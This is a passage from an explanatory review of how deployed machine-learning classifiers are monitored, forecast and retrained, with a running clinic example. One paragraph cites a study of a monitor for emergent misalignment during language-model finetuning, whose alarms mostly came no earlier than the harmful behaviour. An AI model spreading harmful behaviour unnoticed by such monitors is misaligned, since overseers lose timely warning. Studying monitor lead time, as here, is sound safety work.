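Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven data streams, using seven past periods to plan retraining over the next eight. The table shows the combined cost of errors and retraining, summarised over a range of cost ratios, and lower values are better. Perfect foresight is the best schedule when every future error rate is known.

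| Data stream | UPF | Best rival | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.42 |
| Flight delays (airplanes) | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 |
| Fake restaurant and hotel reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3170 |
| Photographs of wild animals | 3.05 | 3.74 | 2.50 |
| Artificial data, inputs change | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| Artificial data, correct labels change | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.063 |

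UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven streams, while CARA did slightly better on flight delays. The best alternative to UPF was a version of CARA on every stream except the animal photographs, where it was a drift detector. On electricity, the animal photographs and the artificial data with changing labels, UPF closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and perfect foresight. Its advantage on the fake reviews was negligible.

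In the electricity results, at a cost ratio of 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while CARA's threshold version retrained 0.33 times and reached 66%. A policy with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%, so UPF still retrained much too rarely when the relative cost of retraining was low. At a ratio of 0.9, UPF almost never retrained, which was close to the best choice.

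The size of these gaps is uncertain. Neither CARA nor perfect foresight retrained at the higher ratio, so their costs should have been identical, but the reported figures are 2.78 and 2.68. The electricity data cover only about 22 periods, and each of the ten trials uses 15 of them, so the trials overlap heavily and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Regol and colleagues also ran CARA without the subtraction meant to stop it from reacting to harder cases.

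UPF's main practical advantage is that it needs little data. The fraud framework needed hundreds of past retrainings, whereas UPF started with 21 measured error rates. When Regol and colleagues reduced the history from seven periods to two, UPF did slightly worse than CARA's threshold version on the electricity stream but better on the other five streams they tried. A clinic that has trained only one classifier could create the older versions retrospectively from stored data if it kept the labels and dates.

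### Do any signals move before performance does?

UPF can detect a decline only after it has begun, so a signal that changes while performance is still good would give an operator more warning.

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, argues that changes in a classifier's inputs can give early warning when they are related to its errors. The proposed method measures how far recent inputs have moved from those at the last retraining, and retrains the classifier when this distance rises unusually far above its recent average. Shikhman used log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions, to compare the method with retraining at every step.

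On three of four data streams, the method had nearly the same log loss as constant retraining, with between 2% and 15% as many retrainings. One of those three, predicting whether share prices would rise the next day, is weak evidence because both approaches did worse than always answering "50%". The method had a log loss of 0.702 and constant retraining 0.698, while always answering "50%" would have given 0.693. The summary of results gives no figures for never retraining, so readers can't tell how much the method gained over doing nothing. On the fourth stream, recordings of heartbeats, the method did much worse than constant retraining, with a log loss of 0.322 compared with 0.129. Shikhman attributes this to changes in normal and abnormal heartbeats that barely affected the overall distribution of inputs.

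A change in which patterns a classifier relies on may also be an early signal. Suppose a classifier can recognise criminal transactions in a payment network from either of two patterns, A and B. If criminals gradually abandon pattern A, the classifier's answers stay correct but depend on B alone. If B then disappears too, performance collapses. A monitor that detected the shift from A to B would give a warning before the collapse.

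*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests this idea on classifiers of graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. A separate program, the explainer, scores how important each link is to the classifier's answer. The paper's main monitor needs no labels after launch and raises an alarm when the kinds of link that mattered most at launch lose importance.

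Performance is measured by how often a set of possible answers contains the correct one. The minimum is 90%, and harm begins when the rate falls below it. Each type of change was simulated 30 times. Each simulation lasted 130 steps, with the change spread over 60 of them. The combined monitor in the last column also raises an alarm when importance moves from some kinds of link to others.

| What changes | Median lead, main monitor | Median lead, combined monitor |
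|---|---|---|
| Links in pattern A thin out | 9 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Nodes in pattern A disappear | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| Nodes disappear and irrelevant links appear | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| New nodes interrupt the links in pattern A | 14 steps late | 8.5 steps |
| Both patterns collapse at once | 1 step late | 0 steps |
| Links unrelated to either pattern become denser everywhere | No alarm, though performance fails | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |
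| Harmless new links appear | No alarm | 1 false alarm in 10 new runs |

When both patterns collapse at once, the classifier never passes through a stage in which it depends on B alone, so even a more sensitive monitor would give no lead time. The main monitor also missed the denser links in every run, because they harmed the classifier without changing which links it relied on. Szandala and Raczkowski had predicted both results, but not the late alarms when new nodes interrupted pattern A. They added the second measure after seeing those alarms.

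Whether there is any warning also depends on the classifier. Of 30 classifiers trained in the same way, 18 remained at least 96% accurate after the researchers deleted pattern A. When nodes disappeared from A, the alarms for these 18 came a median of 29 steps before the harm began. The other 12 had no adequate fallback, and their alarms usually came after the harm had begun. An owner can run this deletion test before launch, but only if they know which pattern is likely to disappear.

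Lead times were longer when more time passed between the start of the change and the harm (correlation 0.79). Part of that correlation is automatic, because an alarm set off by the change can't come before the change starts. A much simpler monitor, which only compares how many links the nodes have, did at least as well on lead time. When both monitors were set to give no false alarms on the harmless change, the median lead was 8 steps for the simpler monitor and 3 for the main explanation monitor.

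Szandala and Raczkowski also used real Bitcoin transactions and added an artificial change in two stages, first removing well-connected nodes and then making criminal transactions resemble legal ones. Their main monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs with this change, a median of 27 steps before the harm, and raised no false alarms in 15 runs without it. But they had scheduled the harmful stage second, so the 27-step lead partly reflects that schedule. None of their label-free monitors gave a warning of a real shock in the same data, the sudden closure of a darknet market. Nobody has shown that explanations give early warning of a gradual, naturally occurring decline in such data.

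The method would suit the clinic poorly, because falling prevalence doesn't affect how the classifier recognises the condition. In the Bitcoin tests, the researchers kept the proportions of criminal and legal transactions fixed so that this kind of change could not affect the explanations. The share of patients flagged is a more direct signal for the clinic.

### Forecasting single failures

Some systems forecast whether the task in progress will fail. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (*Streaming Failure Forecasting*, 2026) developed one for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their monitor is a small neural network that estimates the risk of failure from the control model's internal values during each attempt and raises an alarm if the estimate is high.

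Monitors of this kind usually stay fixed after launch, although lighting, objects and the control model may change. Jadhav and colleagues instead refit the monitor's last layer after every attempt, based on whether the attempt succeeded or failed. They also adjust the alarm threshold after each success to keep the false alarm rate close to 10%.

On ten long simulated tasks, the learning monitor raised early alarms in 48% of failing attempts, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor. It also raised fewer early false alarms, in 7.3% of successful attempts compared with 9.0%. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest successful attempt would have ended, which could still be too late to prevent the failure, for example if the robot had already dropped the cup.

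The cut-off at the shortest success makes the comparison much fairer. In the simulations, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so an alarm based only on unusually long run time would have caught all the failures in one set of tasks, with false alarms in only 10% of successes. With the cut-off, elapsed time had no predictive value.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robots, in which the task and the version of the control model changed without warning. After the change, the frozen monitor had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and the learning monitor had an AUC of 0.66. In the first ten attempts after a change, the two did equally well because the learning monitor had hardly any new outcomes to learn from. Before the change, the learning monitor did worse than the frozen one, with an AUC of 0.56 compared with 0.62.

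These forecasts can help someone decide when to stop the robot, but they predict the outcome of single attempts rather than average performance. Suppose a robot must succeed in at least 80% of its attempts. The monitor could rank every attempt correctly by risk, and the ranking still wouldn't show whether next month's success rate will be 85% or 75%. Averaging the risk scores wouldn't settle this, because they may not be calibrated probabilities. Counting alarms would also be a poor guide, because the monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

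### Scoring a forecast

A monitor can recognise failures almost perfectly and still give no advance warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied monitors for language models that get stuck repeating themselves. Looping responses continue until they reach the maximum length, so a rule that raises an alarm at that length has a nearly perfect AUC, but the alarm comes too late to prevent the loop. Monitors that read different layers of one model all had an AUC above 0.96, but the best flagged seven times as much of the text just before the loop as the worst.

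De Negri and colleagues propose setting the alarm threshold on separate data, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, and then timing each first alarm against the start of the failure. They also compare the results with alarms raised at random. This comparison matters for the clinic too, because if a violation begins in month 17 of a 24-month trial, a warning in a randomly chosen month has a two in three chance of coming before it.

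Comparing the time of an alarm with the time of the failure can show that a supposed early warning only detects failures that have already happened or are happening. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks language models during training for the spread of harmful behaviour. In the 24 cases where both the real and the predicted rate of such behaviour crossed a limit of 6%, the alarm came before the real crossing in 4, at the same time in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead time was zero.

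A warning must also leave enough time to respond. Retraining takes six weeks and arranging a review by doctors takes two, so the clinic should count misses separately for each response. Each warning also needs a deadline for the predicted fall, because "precision will fall below 0.70 at some point" can never be proved a false alarm.

A probability for each date is more useful than a single predicted date. Suppose the clinic considers every slope between 0.4 and 0.7 points a month equally likely. The probability that precision has fallen below 0.70 is then 15% by month 13, 31% by month 14 and 67% by month 17. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) recommends retraining when the probability that conditions have changed exceeds the cost of unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of failing to retrain. Applied to a future violation, this rule means that if failing to retrain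 costs five times as much as retraining unnecessarily, the clinic should act at a probability of 20%, which it reaches soon after month 13. Allowing six weeks for retraining, it should start around month 12. If it relied on the single date of 17 months, it would start more than three months later.

Such probabilities also need checking. Katz suggests proper scoring rules, such as log loss, which give forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The clinic's log loss for a 31% probability of a violation by month 14 is 1.17 if the violation happens by then and 0.37 if it doesn't. Another check is coverage, meaning whether 90% intervals contain the actual date about 90% of the time. Their width matters too, because a very wide interval would nearly always contain the date.

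Coverage is hard to verify with few violations. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the date only 70% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least nine out of ten will contain it. Most operators will never see ten violations from one classifier, so they would have to pool results from many classifiers or replay old data. Katz recommends testing a retraining policy on both known disruptions and quiet periods.

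Any forecast should also do better than assuming no change. Suppose a forecast assumes that prevalence, now 20%, will fall by 0.7 points a month. If it falls by 0.5 points a month instead, the forecast will put precision 4 points too low after a year, while assuming no change would put it 7 points too high. But if prevalence stays at 20%, the forecast will be wrong by 12 points and assuming no change will be exactly right. For a classifier that meets its requirement today, assuming no change never raises a false alarm but misses every violation, so a low average error doesn't show that a forecast is useful as a warning.

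## When the environment model goes out of date

A forecast can fail even if every measurement that goes into it is correct. Suppose the clinic has forecast that precision will fall to 0.70 in month 17. An accurate regional survey supplies the prevalence figures, and prevalence falls by half a point a month, exactly as predicted. Shortly after the forecast, a manufacturer changes one of the blood tests, and the classifier's specificity slips from 0.95 to 0.93 without anyone noticing. The breaking point is now given by

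π / (1 − π) = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.07 / 0.90) = 0.181,

so it is a prevalence of 15.4% instead of 11.5%. Prevalence gets there after about 9 months. The forecast is eight months too late because the link between prevalence and precision has changed.

The clinic would do even worse if it estimated prevalence from the share of patients flagged. At a prevalence of 20%, the classifier now flags 23.6% of patients instead of 22%. Under the old error rates, that implies a prevalence of 21.9%. The clinic would therefore mistake the drop in specificity for a rise in prevalence, which would raise precision. The estimated prevalence would not reach 11.5% until month 21, so the clinic would forecast the violation four months later than before, although the real violation had moved eight months earlier.

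### Four faults and the evidence for each

An environment model can go wrong in at least four ways, and they call for different evidence.

| Fault | Example at the clinic | Evidence | Does it need labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend bends | Prevalence starts to fall by a full point a month | New readings keep landing on the same side of the predicted line | No, if the readings are sound |
| The link to performance changes | Specificity slips to 0.93 for all patients | Follow-up results are worse than the model predicts at the measured prevalence | Yes |
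| The model leaves out a condition | A new laboratory tests a fifth of the patients, and specificity among them is 0.85 | Records show the new laboratory, and false positives cluster among its patients | Only to show that the laboratory matters |
| The sensor drifts | The regional survey starts to read two points too high | The survey disagrees with an independent measurement | Yes for prevalence, but a rain gauge needs only a second gauge |

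A change in the trend's slope is the easiest fault to find, but finding it still takes time. If the faster fall begins in month 6, prevalence reaches 11.5% in month 11 or 12. Three months after the change, prevalence is only 1.5 percentage points below the old trend line. That gap is about the standard error of one monthly estimate based on the share of patients flagged, so the clinic would need several monthly estimates to be sure.

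The clinic needs labels to detect a changed link because it can't tell from patient records alone how many flagged patients have the condition. It can detect the change early by comparing its follow-up results with the forecast as well as with the requirement. At a prevalence of 20%, the model predicts a precision of 0.82, but true precision after the change is 0.76. A test against the required 0.70 would raise no alarm. A test against the predicted 0.82 needs about 320 flagged patients, or six weeks of screening, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a label delay of two months, the clinic would know after about three and a half months, nearly six months before the violation.

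The new laboratory omitted from the model produces the same overall specificity as the changed blood test, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93. The clinic can distinguish the two causes only by breaking down the results by laboratory. If the new laboratory is the cause, 24 of the 56 false positives per 1,000 patients would come from the fifth of patients it tests. The clinic could then fix the laboratory's procedure instead of retraining the classifier.

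A drifting survey delays the warning. If it reads two points too high and prevalence falls by half a point a month, the clinic detects the breaking point four months late. More readings don't help, because they average out random noise but not a constant error.

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list 15 sources of uncertainty in software that changes its own behaviour while running. These include rough counterparts of all four faults: future parameter values, model drift, incompleteness and noise in sensing. They warn that the sources rarely occur independently and that their effects often compound. The changed blood test is an example if the clinic estimates prevalence from the share of patients flagged, because the same change then corrupts both the link and the sensor.

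### Re-estimating the model's numbers

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the model from new data. For a probability in a Markov chain, the usual Bayesian rule combines an earlier estimate with new observations:

new estimate = (*n*₀ × old estimate + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of new cases, *k* is the number in which the event happened, and *n*₀ is the weight given to the old estimate, measured in cases. In *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) trace the formula's use on running systems to the KAMI framework.

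The clinic's initial false positive rate of 5% was estimated from 800 patients without the condition. Suppose the rate rises to 7%, so that the next month's 800 such patients produce 56 false positives. The new estimate is (40 + 56) / 1,600, or 6%, which is halfway to the true rate. If the rate instead rose after two years at 5%, the old estimate would rest on about 20,000 patients, and nine months later the new estimate would still be only about 5.5%. Later versions of KAMI reduce this problem by giving older observations less weight.

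A good starting estimate also matters, and experts often can't provide one for each step in a model. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, derives starting estimates from observed results for the whole system. In their example, engineers know from 200 past missions that a fruit-picking robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but they don't know how often each step fails. EPIK searches for step probabilities that would reproduce the known results, then uses them to estimate an unrecorded quantity, such as energy use. In a controlled test with one unknown probability, its average estimates were within 0.004 of the true values.

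EPIK does this before deployment, so it doesn't detect a change or update the model during operation. It also assumes that the model's structure is correct, and a missing condition would make its output wrong. Gerasimou and Zhao point out that different sets of step probabilities can fit the same results. Likewise, at the clinic, a precision of 0.70 fits both a prevalence of 11.5% with a specificity of 0.95 and a prevalence of 15.4% with a specificity of 0.93.

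A second observation settles the matter. The classifier flags 14.8% of patients in one case and 19.7% in the other. If *F* is the share of patients flagged, *P* is precision from the follow-up results and sensitivity is still 0.90, then

prevalence = *P* × *F* / 0.90, and

false positive rate = *F* × (1 − *P*) / (1 − prevalence).

With *P* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.197, these give a prevalence of 15.4% and a false positive rate of 7%. The clinic can then recalculate its breaking point.

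### Finding the date of a sudden change

Averaging over old and new data works badly after an abrupt change. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, iCPD, that finds the date of the change and restarts the estimate from there. iCPD uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values. For example, if the clinic knows only that its false positive rate is between 5% and 7%, a prevalence of 16% implies a precision between 0.71 and 0.77.

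The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate a range.** In the main tests, the user's starting guess was a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, worth between 10 and 300 observations. While the observed frequency stays inside that range, new data narrow the estimate. After 500 observations at a frequency of 0.3, it runs from 0.26 to 0.34.
2. **Watch the width.** If the observed frequency leaves the starting range, the data contradict the guess. How far the estimate moves then depends on whether the guess was worth 10 observations or 300, so the range widens. This triggers the next step.
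3. **Locate the change.** For each possible date, the software calculates how well one constant probability before it and another after it would explain the data. It draws a sample of likely dates, takes their average as the estimated date, and uses the corresponding later frequencies as a new starting range.
4. **Correct the record.** The software recalculates all estimates since that date, and a model checker uses them to test the requirement again.

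Checking the width takes almost no computing time, and the search for a date took less than a second in each test. The table shows results on simulated data, each apparently from a single run.

| Change in the true probability | When it changed (observation) | Alarm | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3 to 0.7, early | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
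| 0.3 to 0.4 | 500 | None | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 and back | 500 and 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 and back, briefly | 500 and 600 | None | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7, gradually | 500 to 900 | 1,003 | 651 |
| No change | – | None | – |

The estimated dates of the sudden changes were accurate, but the alarms came late, mostly because of the starting range. After 500 observations at 0.3 and *m* more at 0.7, the overall frequency is (150 + 0.7*m*) / (500 + *m*), which passes 0.4 when *m* is about 167. If the change is to 0.5 instead, *m* has to reach 500. If it is to 0.4, the overall frequency approaches 0.4 but would pass it only by chance.

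Zhao and colleagues made the method more sensitive in two ways. Using only the latest 500 observations let it detect the small change, at observation 924. A narrower starting range let it detect the start of the brief change, though it missed the return to normal. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms on data that never changed. The false alarms did little harm to the estimates, because the range nearly always still contained the true probability.

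Suppose the clinic's starting range for the false positive rate is 4% to 6%. If the rate rose to 7% right after launch, the overall rate since launch would pass 6% in about a month. If the rise came after two good years, the overall rate would take 25 months to pass 6%. If the clinic used only the latest three months of data, the measured rate would take about six weeks plus the label delay to pass 6%, whenever the rise happened.

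In a further simulation, an underwater vehicle had to make at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it surveyed. After 300 seconds, its sensor slowed from six readings per second to two. The method raised an alarm at 358 seconds and estimated that the change had happened at 299 seconds. The model checker then showed that the vehicle was violating its requirement. The vehicle could use the estimated time to find where the shortfall began, then go back and survey that stretch again. The method detected the violation only after it had begun, and forecasting it would also require a model of how the sensor wears out.

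*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) also describes a method that learns ranges during operation, for models where events can happen at any time instead of in fixed steps.

### Monitoring the assumptions

An operator can also write down a forecast's assumptions and monitor each one separately. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, describe software monitors built from a requirement and a system model, which represents the assumptions. Such a monitor can check whether the system's behaviour still fits the model, as well as whether it meets the requirement.

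That check gives a definite answer when behaviour clearly contradicts an assumption. With noisy data, a monitor can instead give a probability that the assumption holds, and the operator has to combine several of these. Suppose the clinic's forecast depends on all of the following:

- Prevalence is still following its trend (confidence 0.95).
- Sensitivity and specificity haven't changed (0.90).
- No new condition affects performance (0.90).

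If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77. They may not be independent, since a new laboratory could make two of them false at once. Without assuming independence, the clinic knows only that the probability is between 0.75 and 0.90. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the chances of failure (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10), and the upper limit is the lowest of the three confidences.

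Some arguments include alternative conditions. For example, precision might stay acceptable if either specificity has held or doctors are removing the extra false positives before referral. Confidence that at least one of these conditions holds is at least as high as confidence in the more likely one.

These calculations are only as accurate as their inputs. Each monitor's confidence has to be calibrated, and the clinic needs past cases to check that it is. The 0.90 for sensitivity and specificity also has to come from labels. A broken assumption doesn't always mean a violation. If specificity had risen to 0.96, the assumption would be false, but the classifier would have more time left than forecast.

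### Prediction intervals that adjust

Conformal prediction calculates an interval from the size of past errors. If 90% of the clinic's past forecasts of next month's precision were within 4 points of the truth, the next forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 4 points. This works if new errors resemble old ones. After the drop in specificity, the forecast is more than 5 points too high, so the true precision would fall below the interval month after month.

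Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after each outcome. The user chooses a target miss rate α, such as 10%, and a step size γ. The method then keeps a working miss rate, α*ₜ*, and updates it by

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. With their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval a little. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points.

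Over *T* outcomes, the actual share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (*T*γ).

This holds however the data change. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, the limit is 181/*T*, so it takes about 18,000 outcomes to bring it down to one percentage point. With 24 monthly readings, the limit is 7.5, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 1.

If the clinic used a much larger step of 0.5, the limit after 24 months would be about 12 percentage points. But a single miss would then lower the working rate from 10% to −35%, and when the rate is negative, the method produces an interval that includes every possible value. The rate would take seven months to return to zero, and during that time the guarantee would still hold but the forecasts would be useless.

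The method did well on long records. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate each day. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which fixed intervals had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adjusted intervals kept close to 90% coverage throughout. Gibbs and Candès also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate how results arrive on election night. Fixed intervals lost coverage when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adjusted ones stayed near 90%.

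Faster adjustment is possible. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) introduced an abrupt change into simulated data after 250 steps. In one setting, its method covered 90.5% of outcomes with intervals that averaged 2.9 wide. Four other methods, which used Gibbs and Candès's rule without retrospective adjustment, covered between 91% and 96%, but their intervals were 3.9 to 6.3 wide.

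If the operator knows what type of change to expect, a more specific method may be enough. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) mentions versions of conformal prediction for covariate shift and label shift. Robust conformal prediction, which Cauchois and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead widens the interval in advance, based on a limit the user sets on how different the new data can be. For example, if no event's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points, an interval that covers 95% of old errors will cover at least 90% of new ones. This needs no new labels, but the method can't show whether the 5-point limit is right.

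The adjusted intervals need an outcome for every forecast, and Gibbs and Candès name delayed outcomes as an open problem. Long-range forecasts always have this delay. If the clinic forecasts precision a year ahead, it must wait a year for the first outcome, and the specificity value it used may have been wrong for most of that time. The method is therefore much better suited to forecasting next month's precision than to predicting the date of a violation in month 17.

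### Monitors that share the model's mistake

Several of these checks would be useless if they took their evidence from the faulty model. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this with robots. Their robots use a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A safety filter trained on those predictions overrides actions that seem likely to end badly, so if the world model underestimates the risk of an action, the filter does too.

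In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Cao and Bansal compared three warning signals:

- One existing method measures disagreement among several networks that predict the next state. They all made similar wrong predictions, so disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.
- Another compares the filter's safety estimate with a second estimate from the same model. The two remained consistent with each other for several steps after the car sped up, and the car crashed.
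- Cao and Bansal's method compares the predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area.

The filter uses Gibbs and Candès's rule to turn recent errors into a range of possible states, then evaluates safety at the worst state in that range. In the simulation, it steered the car away in time.

Another test replayed recorded successful and failed throws by a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the world model received outdated images, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The disagreement method also did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, so disagreement can sometimes be a useful signal.

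In simulated tests with the same type of robot arm, the new method left more tasks unfinished when conditions changed. The disagreement method had fewer failures, but mainly because its robot often stalled. Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The evidence it uses also isn't fully independent of the world model, which converts the camera image into a state.

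The clinic's signals could fail in a similar way. If it built five models of prevalence from the share of patients flagged, the drop in specificity would appear as a rise in prevalence in all five, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

### Does every monitor need another monitor?

If the environment model needs a monitor because it can go out of date, the monitor seems to need one too. A change detector's starting range may no longer suit the data, and an assumption monitor's calibration may no longer be accurate. Weyns and colleagues accept this point and require operators to provide evidence for the components, human activities and processes that produce all the other evidence. Their example is a model checker, which would itself need certification before anyone relied on it during operation.

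Adding more monitors that depend on the share of patients flagged doesn't solve the problem, because they can all miss the same fault.

A better reply is that the chain can end in a small, steady stream of labelled audits, which don't depend on the environment model. The clinic already examines every patient the classifier flags, and it could also examine 100 randomly chosen patients a month whom the classifier passed. The resulting estimates depend on random selection and on the quality of the examination, so they remain valid if the trend changes, if specificity falls or if nobody anticipated the new laboratory. Without the random sample, the classifier's decisions would determine which patients the clinic checks.

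Even a small audit can expose a large error in the environment model. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.54 at a prevalence of 20%, the drop in the share of patients flagged would wrongly suggest a fall in prevalence. But one month's audit of 100 passed patients would find about 11 missed cases instead of two or three, which would be enough to show that the model was wrong.

Small errors take longer to detect. If sensitivity fell only to 0.85, the audit would find about four missed cases per 100 passed patients, and the clinic would need about a year of samples to have a good chance of noticing the drop. Conditions that apply to few patients are even harder to detect. If the new laboratory tested 2% of patients, a month's sample would include about two of them.

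The audit also relies on the follow-up examination, so the examination needs checking too. A new scanner, for example, could change which patients count as having the condition. The clinic can have a second doctor examine some patients independently, or reread old scans with well-established diagnoses. These checks take little work because they need few cases and the examination changes less often than the patients do. They can still miss errors, since two doctors with the same training may make the same mistake.

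Audits measure only present conditions. If an audit finds that specificity is now 0.93, the clinic can correct its forecast from month 17 to month 9, but it still can't tell from the audit that prevalence will begin to fall faster next month.

The most serious gap is a sudden change between audits. Suppose a faulty batch of blood tests lowers specificity to 0.90 overnight. At a prevalence of 20%, precision drops to 0.69 the same day, so there is no lead time. If labels take two months and the clinic reviews its results monthly, it may not find out for three months. In that time it would send an extra 120 or so people for examinations they didn't need. Doctors could shorten the delay by reviewing every flagged patient for a few weeks after any change of supplier or equipment, but only for changes that the clinic knows about.

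## When the classifier's decisions change the data used to check it

An audit is independent of the classifier only if nobody acts on the prediction before the correct answer is known. The clinic's audit meets this requirement because patients already have the condition when the classifier flags them, and the follow-up examination comes before any treatment. Many classifiers predict events that haven't happened yet, and people use the predictions to change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction.

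A classifier's decisions can distort the data used to check it. In medicine, a warning can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, so a correct warning is recorded as a false positive. In lending, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. In fraud and malware detection, criminals notice what the classifier catches and change their methods.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

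Suppose a hospital's classifier predicts septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure drop dangerously. It flags 100 patients, all of whom would go into shock without extra treatment, so its precision is 1.00. Doctors treat them and prevent 40 of the cases. The records now contain 60 true positives and 40 false positives, which gives a precision of 0.60, although the classifier hasn't changed. If it also missed 20 patients who went into shock, its measured sensitivity would fall from 100/120, or 0.83, to 60/80, or 0.75.

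With a minimum precision of 0.70, this would set off an alarm. Even if true precision were 0.82, preventing about 15% of the events among flagged patients would push measured precision below 0.70. A sequential test wouldn't help, because measured precision really would be too low. The requirement therefore has to specify whether precision is based on what happened or on what would have happened without the warning.

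The same effect can hide a real violation. If true precision is 0.82 and treatment prevents 40% of the events, measured precision is 0.49. Suppose true precision then falls to 0.65, and doctors have grown tired of the alerts, so treatment prevents only 10% of the events. Measured precision rises to 0.59.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the distortion in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% below its true value and measured sensitivity was about 40% below.

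A prediction can come true because people act on it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The policy therefore shortens the lives of the patients who already had the worse outlook, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

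They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, decisions based on it either haven't changed anyone's treatment or have changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that required calibration to stay the same in its routine records would therefore accept only useless models. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, but they show that a stable performance score doesn't prove a model is safe. AUC can even fall when a model is helping patients, and withdrawing the model because of that fall would harm them.

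Retraining on such data builds the distortion into the next classifier. In the septic shock example, the retrained classifier would estimate a 60% risk for similar patients. If the hospital flags only patients with an estimated risk above 65%, it stops flagging these patients, doctors stop treating them early, and all 100 go into shock. Retraining on those results raises the estimate back to 100%, and the cycle starts again.

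When a model's predictions are self-fulfilling, retraining makes them steadily worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, below the hospital's cut-off of 10%. Such patients no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%.

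*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises this concern about SPARRA, a deployed score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. General practitioners already saw the scores from version 3 and could act on them, so the data for version 4 may partly reflect what they did in response.

### Outcomes that exist only for approved cases

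A lender that checks its classifier on past customers sees only people whom an earlier classifier already considered safe, a problem known as selective labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting error in simulated lending. The share of a new classifier's approved loans that would go bad was estimated at about 1.4% using data on accepted customers, but was about 21% among representative applicants.

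They also had real data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. The usual check, which uses only accepted customers, misjudged the AUC by about 0.12. Giving more weight to accepted customers who resembled rejected ones didn't help, since some kinds of applicant appear only among the rejected. A third method used an existing score to estimate each rejected applicant's risk, filled in the missing outcomes at random based on those estimates, and averaged the results over many repetitions. It reduced the error to 0.01. In the simulations, this method beat ignoring the rejected applicants even when the risk estimates were poor.

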